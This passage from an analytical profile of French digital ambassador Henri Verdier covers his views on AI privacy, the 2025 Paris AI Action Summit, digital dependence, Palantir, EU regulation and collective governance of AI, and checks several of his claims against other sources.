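After becoming ambassador, Verdier gave his first widely reported warning about AI, which concerned privacy. At RightsCon, a digital rights conference in Tunis, he told the Thomson Reuters Foundation on 13 June 2019 that governments and companies could use ordinary data to predict things people had never disclosed. He said an employer or insurer might reject someone because a model predicted depression, and a government might use a prediction of someone's sexual orientation against them. He cited studies that used bank data to predict divorce two years ahead. BusinessLIVE published the story as *All secrets revealed in the age of AI, says French digital envoy* (2019).

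The EU's data protection law had been in force for a year, but Verdier thought it did not go far enough. Such laws mainly protect people by controlling how others collect and use their data, which helps less when a model can infer a secret from harmless facts or from what a person's friends post. He therefore wanted society to decide which things nobody should be allowed to predict. French lenders, for example, may not use a person's religion to calculate a credit score. Such a ban would be hard to enforce, because a model can infer religion from an address or a shopping list even if nobody intends it to.

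The danger he described came from the people using AI, rather than from systems escaping human control. His early diplomatic work on AI was also mostly about ethics. In 2019 he took part in the Council of Europe's committee on AI and in the creation of the Global Partnership on AI, which France and Canada had initiated the year before. In its French report, the ministry describes him as "associated" with the partnership, but in the English summary it says he led the negotiations jointly with another department. The plan for the partnership included a centre of expertise at Inria, whose foundation he now runs. By February 2025 the partnership had 44 member countries.

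That month France held the AI Action Summit in Paris, with India as co-chair. Earlier summits had concentrated on safety, but Macron wanted this one to be about opportunity and adoption, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS. Verdier was the summit's envoy for global AI governance. The organisers hoped to coordinate existing initiatives rather than create one body in charge of everything, as they explained in their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*.

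For seven months, Verdier led a working group of 52 participants: 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations. That was fewer than the 70 partners in the press kit. Canada had also agreed to co-chair, according to a joint declaration on the website of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada. But the group's conclusions carry only the names of Verdier and Abhishek Singh, a senior official in India's technology ministry (Singh and Verdier, in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*).

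The group's main product was a map of the subjects that AI governance should cover, meant to reveal gaps and overlaps. "Governance" here included codes of conduct, voluntary commitments and open standards as well as law. The first part lists five principles, such as transparency and accountability, which are essentially those the OECD adopted in 2019. The newer material is closer to Verdier's own interests, covering market structure, linguistic diversity and democratic access to AI, and it treats public infrastructure and open standards as at least as important as official texts. Singh and Verdier also warned that a frenetic race could become a "race to the bottom" on safety and human dignity.

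The members did not agree on how to make different countries' rules and standards work together, the hardest practical problem in the field. Singh and Verdier concluded that the world needed to design a system of AI governance, but admitted that the group had not properly debated this. The group also compiled a review of existing initiatives, based on their organisers' declarations. The rapporteurs decided not to publish it because they had neither the capacity nor the legitimacy to check those declarations. The review went to the members, the organisations concerned and the officials implementing the UN's Global Digital Compact.

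The foreign ministry counts the map among the summit's results. The summit ended with a declaration calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI and warning against market concentration. Participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). Fifty-eight countries signed the declaration, including China and India, as reported in The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The European Union and the African Union Commission also signed.

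The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The first complaint concerned Verdier's own subject, and his group's conclusions do little to answer it. *Leaked*, Transformer's article on a draft of the declaration, argued from the safety side that the draft barely dealt even with present-day harms, offering little more than "observatories" to study AI's effects on energy and work.

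### Influence and succession

Renaissance Numérique published its assessment in July 2025, when the government was about to replace Verdier. The assessment credits him with giving French digital diplomacy a face and a presence in many forums, from the UN to informal partnerships. Other departments in the ministry gradually learned to consult him early, because his public statements committed France.

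Yet the study calls the post "very marginal" in influence and resources. Other departments often paid him little attention, and some bypassed him altogether on cybersecurity and disinformation, which he had made priorities in 2019. On AI, the president's office took charge of the Paris summit and left him mainly with the working group. The think tank welcomed the president's interest but thought it diluted the ambassador's role.

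These judgments are compatible. Verdier was most effective when he had a specific text to negotiate and the president's support, as with the Christchurch Call. He had much less influence over subjects that a larger department wanted to control.

The Cour des comptes examined the thematic ambassadors as a group in 2025. According to Renaissance Numérique, it proposed that the ministry bring them all together once a year to discuss staffing, budgets and accountability. It also proposed that smaller groups, such as the ambassadors for terrorism, criminal threats and digital affairs, meet informally two or three times a year. These modest proposals suggest that the ambassadors had been working largely on their own.

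The exact date of Verdier's departure is unclear, but by October 2025 he was at the Inria Foundation. His successor, Clara Chappaz, had been the minister responsible for AI and digital affairs until 5 October. A decree of 10 December 2025 named her ambassador for digital affairs and artificial intelligence. *Délibération n° 2025-388 du 16 décembre 2025 relative à la mobilité professionnelle* (2025), an opinion by France's transparency authority (HATVP) on her plan to open a consultancy, cites the decree.

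Five months earlier, Renaissance Numérique had advised against adding AI to the title, fearing that it would sideline the rest of the job. So far the brief looks as broad as before. According to ActuIA's trade press profile *Clara Chappaz*, it includes European digital sovereignty, cybersecurity, disinformation and the protection of children online.

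## The Inria Foundation and his positions on AI and digital dependence since October 2025

### The foundation

Inria announced on 15 October 2025 that Verdier would run its foundation. The foundation uses money from partners and patrons to support research and innovation in health, the environment, education and trust. This list of fields comes from the foundation's own description, which was written before Verdier arrived and is reproduced in the company database Motherbase. Normandie pour la Paix's *Inria Foundation* notes that Inria backs the foundation. Inria's chief executive, Bruno Sportisse, also chaired the foundation when it wrote the description. The foundation's budget and Verdier's instructions are unclear.

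The day after the announcement, Inria's alumni association reported in a headline that the foundation was launching a large study of open-source AI adoption. The headline still appears beside Inria+alumni's *Our new Board of Directors* (2026). The subject suits Verdier, but he probably inherited the study, since one that large would take more than a day to plan. No results seem to have appeared by early December 2026.

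His first year in the job is therefore easier to follow through his statements than through the foundation's output. He was also speaking for himself. When he testified to the Assemblée nationale on 10 March 2026, he told the deputies that he did not represent Inria.

### The case against dependence

Verdier was the first witness in the inquiry into France's dependence on foreign digital technology. He said the debate focused too much on cloud services, where French companies were technically as good as their competitors and mainly needed customers. France also depended on foreign hardware, social networks and search engines, and large American companies were laying about 80% of new undersea cables. Even measurements of tides and Mont Blanc's height relied on an American system that, he said, had gone almost a decade without funding.

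He thought the economic damage went beyond the price of licences. His example was Deliveroo riders, who take instructions from an algorithm and whose hourly pay, he said, had fallen by 35% in two years. A manufacturer could end up in the same position if another company controlled the software and data that made its products valuable. The manufacturer would still make the goods, but the software company could keep changing what it charged until it had taken most of the profit.

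Dependence also made spying easier, because American law gives the government access to data held by companies under its jurisdiction. It left people exposed to sanctions too. In August 2025, the United States sanctioned Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who was on the panel that issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. Verdier said that Guillou lost access overnight to Uber, Amazon and Netflix, and even to some French services that relied on an American company such as PayPal for part of the transaction.

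He got some details wrong. He said President Trump had used sanctions designed for the terrorist group Islamic State, but the order against the court rests on a general emergency powers law from 1977. He also said the EU had never activated its blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions. The EU has used it against American measures on Cuba and Iran, though it had not extended it to the sanctions on the court's judges. These mistakes do not weaken the example much, because a European judge still lost everyday services in Europe as a result of a decision in Washington, and European companies helped carry it out.

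Verdier wanted France to have enough alternatives, and enough that others needed, to refuse terms it disliked. He called this increasing one's "degrees of freedom", and his failed exit clause for the 2015 cloud contract was an example. He did not conclude that France should make everything itself, and said that even the United States depends on others. He recalled that China had answered new American tariffs by threatening to raise the price of rare earths, and that the dispute was over in three weeks.

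He named four means of getting there:

- supporting start-ups
- building complete national supply chains in some industries, as France does in defence
- regulating more firmly
- encouraging open standards, along with free software and digital commons.

He saw a market with a hundred honest competitors, whatever their nationality, as a healthy form of sovereignty. He said a French monopoly would be no better for democracy or competition than an American one, because "changing the nationality of the tyrant" was not enough.

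The four means can conflict. A government that wants a national champion has a reason to regulate it lightly, and open standards make it easier for the champion's customers to leave. Verdier did not say how he would choose among the means, except that each sector needed its own answer.

He also thought that public purchasing mattered less than many French companies believed, because the United States had far more to spend. As an illustration, he put American military spending at $1,000 billion and French spending at $2.6 billion. The United States does spend far more, but France spends more than €50 billion a year on defence, about twenty times the figure he gave. He either misspoke or was transcribed incorrectly.

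The inquiry adopted its report on 8 July 2026, after 45 hearings. It described France as "vassalised" and made 18 recommendations and 29 proposals, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. In *Une enquête sur nos vulnérabilités*, the inquiry's rapporteur, Chatelain, called for an open, decentralised model based on digital commons. This is close to Verdier's position, but it is hard to say how much his testimony added, because the inquiry heard 112 people and Chatelain had read his work on the state as a platform before questioning him.

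### India as a model

Verdier's main example of a successful state as a platform was India's payment system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI).

When a customer scans a shopkeeper's code with a payment app, the app sends the request through a central switch to the customer's bank, which checks the PIN and debits the account. The switch then sends the shopkeeper's bank an instruction to credit the same amount. The app never holds the money. Since it works with every bank in the system, the customer can change apps without changing banks.

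According to Verdier, the state requires every bank to offer the necessary APIs for free, and more than 600 competing private services use them. Google has most of the market but owns neither the data nor the infrastructure, so it cannot disconnect its competitors. He added that such a system is cheap because it consists mainly of rules and interfaces rather than large data centres.

The figures are less encouraging than he made them sound. The number 600 is close to the number of banks connected to UPI, and there are far fewer independent payment apps. The largest app is PhonePe, which Walmart controls, followed by Google Pay, and together they handle around 80% of payments. The bank-owned company that runs the switch planned to cap each app at 30% of the market but has repeatedly postponed the limit. Public infrastructure has not prevented concentration, but it has made it less dangerous,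 because a customer who leaves Google Pay can still pay every shop that accepts UPI.

Verdier's other example was a taxi app in Bangalore. He said rickshaw drivers were tired of giving 40% of their income to Uber, so their union ordered its own app from a small local firm for about €5,000. The price was low because an open standard called Beckn already described journeys, identities and payments. He appears to have meant Namma Yatri. But Juspay, the company that built it, is a large payments business, and the app later raised $11 million from investors including Google. The union may have paid €5,000, but developing and running the service must have cost more.

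His argument was stronger when he drew on the reasoning he had heard from the Indian designers. They thought the state should step in when a monopoly could capture a market, or when almost everyone needs a service and charging for each use would be wasteful, as with digital identity. They also wanted it to act when an intermediary serves two sides and could cheat both, as a taxi platform can with drivers and passengers. They left everything else to private companies. DINSIC had never had such a clear test for what the state should build.

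### Palantir

The American company Palantir sells software that combines large amounts of data from different sources and finds connections in it. France's domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, has used it for nearly a decade. When a deputy asked Verdier about the contract, he answered that, since he was under oath, he had to say he had always thought it was a mistake.

At DINSIC, Verdier had no authority over the DGSI, and he had neither audited its contract with Palantir nor taken part in the decision. When he raised his concerns, he was told that the sensitive data were on machines cut off from the network, where Palantir could not reach them. He was willing to believe this, but his main worry was that the DGSI would come to rely on software it could not replace. Palantir could then raise its prices, or threaten to withdraw during a trade dispute, and the DGSI would no longer know how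 to do the work itself.

A deputy went further in a written question to the Assemblée nationale, warning that Palantir could stop maintaining the software overnight and leave the DGSI without it within months, and that there was no guarantee against data being copied during maintenance. The deputy also said that the service's own teams refused to install the software on counter-espionage computers. If so, those teams did not fully trust the assurance Verdier had received.

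In December 2025, Palantir announced a three-year renewal of its contract with the DGSI. Six months later, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that the DGSI would switch to ArgonOS, made by the French company ChapsVision (The Next Web, *France’s intelligence service is dropping Palantir for a homegrown rival*). The change will probably take several years, and Palantir replied that its contract remained fully in force (Landauro, *French domestic spy agency ditches Palantir for local rival, PM says*).

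The slow departure supports Verdier's warning about lock-in, but the solution is only partly the one he wanted. He had asked for European data-processing capabilities rather than a European Palantir, and a single French supplier could become just as difficult to leave. That depends largely on whether the DGSI can move its data out of ArgonOS and whether it trains people to do so.

### European regulation

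Verdier believes that the EU is the right level for regulation, because companies want one set of rules and cannot easily give up such a large market. He gave the example of Google News, which Google closed in Spain when the country tried to make it pay newspapers. Google began paying after the EU adopted its copyright directive. Verdier did not mention that Google at first resisted paying in France too, and that the French competition authority fined it €500 million in 2021 for failing to negotiate properly. National enforcement also helped, along with the size of the European market.

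He called the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act "magnificent", elegant and concise. The first deals with online content and the second with the market power of the largest platforms. He particularly liked that the Digital Services Act does not make governments the judges of truth. Companies choose how to deal with problems such as harassment and terrorist content, and must then account for what they did.

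He was less sure that the EU would dare to enforce these laws. He said that JD Vance had threatened, in a very official setting, to take the United States out of NATO if Europe fined an American social network. Vance had actually made a similar but looser threat on a podcast in 2024, before becoming vice-president. By the time Verdier testified, the European Commission had fined the social network X €120 million, in December 2025, and the United States had responded by banning the former commissioner Thierry Breton and four others from entering the country. The fine showed that the EU would use the law, though it was small for a company of that size.

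His opinion of the AI Act was much lower. He told the deputies that it had 450 pages, that nobody could explain it any more, and that lobbyists had deliberately made it complicated. The Act takes up 144 pages in the EU's Official Journal, though his figure may come from earlier versions with wider spacing. The Digital Services Act, which he praised for its brevity, takes up 102 pages there, so the difference is smaller than he implied.

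The Act's basic structure is also fairly easy to explain. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes strict requirements on risky ones, such as software for selecting job applicants. Chatbots must tell people that they are machines, and developers of general-purpose models have separate rules. Most other AI software has few obligations. A defender of the Act could add that much of its text defines which uses are risky, and that a shorter law would leave companies to find out in court. Verdier has a better case on the details, because companies must often work out how the Act fits with product safety and privacy laws.

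He still supported regulation and rejected the idea that it always harms innovation. He said that strict European safety standards had helped Airbus win customers from Boeing. Asked about the Commission's "digital omnibus", a proposal to simplify several of these laws, he said he had not studied it closely but that everyone he had consulted was worried.

### The race for size

Verdier told the inquiry that Europe was trapped in a race to build ever larger AI. He said the race rested on the belief that one or two systems with trillions of parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and gigantic data centres would inevitably dominate. He added that China, India and many European researchers did not think this was the future, and he called Europe's acceptance of the idea a form of ideological domination.

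He is probably wrong about China. Chinese companies also build very large models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in 2025, which has a trillion parameters. They do use computing power carefully. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each piece of text, which makes it much cheaper to run. But American export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy, so they economize partly because they have to. Their restraint does not show that they would refuse more computing power.

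In late 2026 the strongest public models still come from American companies with enormous data centres, and the best downloadable models, mostly Chinese, are some months behind. Size is not the only thing that matters, but no company has yet built a leading model without a great deal of computing power.

Verdier's alternative was industrial AI. He dismissed large language models as programs intended for "the market and marketing", a description that was already out of date because these models were writing much of the world's new software. But he saw an opening for Europe in factories, since manufacturers have data that are not on the public internet and would pay for results instead of watching advertisements. He suggested aiming to cut factories' use of energy and raw materials by 30%, which would help both the climate and European industry.

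Others in France and Germany were already working on this. In April 2026, IMT (2026), the successor to Verdier's former employer Institut Télécom, presented a French-German report on AI for industry. The report's proposals are meant to contribute to a European project that lets governments subsidise work of common interest, with manufacturers' needs determining the research.

The best argument for Verdier's strategy is that Europe can benefit from the AI race without winning it. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports lower costs, growing adoption and a narrowing performance gap for open models. The organisation promotes open source, but the trend is real. A European company can download an open model, adapt it to its own machines and keep using it even if relations with the supplier's country break down. Spending the same money on a slightly weaker copy of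 an American model would achieve less.

However, general models are also getting better at industrial tasks, and a company a few months behind may lose to a competitor with the best one. American and Chinese developers may also stop releasing their models. In the Assemblée nationale, a deputy asked the economy minister what France would rely on when a foreign power "again" cut off access to AI. The deputy wanted Europe to control the whole chain, from electricity and chips to models, which industrial AI alone would not provide.

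The French government has been trying to do both. It announced €109 billion of AI investment at the Paris summit in February 2025 and another €655 million of public money in June 2026, according to Valentin's *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*. Most of the first sum was private money for data centres. When a deputy asked Verdier about one of these, a giant campus at Fouju, near Paris, with $35 billion from an Abu Dhabi fund, he did not oppose it. He said that France needed investment and that a data centre could not leave the country overnight. The building would indeed stay in France, but its owners can still decide who uses the chips.

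Verdier ended his testimony on a hopeful note, saying that dominant positions in digital technology rarely last and that new giants can overturn the old ones within five years. But Amazon, Apple and Facebook, which he held up as champions in *L'Âge de la multitude* in 2012, are still among the most powerful companies in the world.

### "Towards a Collective Ownership of AI"

Later in 2026, a week after a G7 meeting, Verdier made a more political argument in the Open Government Partnership's *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI*. He wants the people affected by AI to help decide how it develops. The English title suggests public ownership of AI companies or their models, which he does not propose. The French title, *Vers une appropriation collective de l'IA*, is clearer because "appropriation" can also mean making something one's own.

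In *Collective ownership of AI* (2024), Markus Furendal, a political scientist at Stockholm University, discusses the literal version. One argument he considers is that AI companies train their systems by enclosing data, much as landowners once fenced off common land, so the public has a claim to the result. Verdier does not use this argument in the essay, though it would have suited him, as he had written about unpaid contributors and digital commons for years.

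He starts from the premise that a handful of companies, investors and researchers are directing a change that affects everyone. Governments have agreed on broad principles, he writes, but have done almost nothing to alter Silicon Valley's course. He calls Europe's laws, including the AI Act, commendable efforts, but thinks they do not address the need for a democratic debate about what people want from the technology.

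He gives three examples of harm: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the algorithm used to mark British A-levels, and the Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud. The cases are serious but are weak evidence about modern AI. Robodebt created false debts largely by spreading people's annual income evenly across the year, which needs only simple arithmetic. But the cases show how much damage an official system can do when people cannot easily challenge its decisions, and this would be just as true of a more advanced system.

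Verdier thinks the next two years will be decisive because governments are now choosing suppliers and writing rules that will be hard to change later. He wants citizens involved before those decisions are settled. The Dominican Republic is writing an AI code of ethics with civil society groups, Colombian researchers and campaigners are drafting a bill, and Nigeria has promised an inclusive framework for digital governance. All three efforts are at an early stage, and he cites no case in which public deliberation changed what an AI company did.

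If companies have ignored the principles that governments agreed on, they could ignore a citizens' assembly too. The essay's main gap is that Verdier says infrastructure and institutions must be part of the answer but does not describe them. His testimony covered more practical tools, namely public purchasing, open standards and competition law, which all give governments some power over suppliers. Citizens could help decide how to use that power.

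He mentions catastrophic risk only briefly. In the essay he complains that discussions of "AI safety" have often been about "the unknown existential risks of tomorrow" while present harms go unaddressed. He does not say whether he thinks those risks are real, and in his testimony he did not discuss loss of control over AI.
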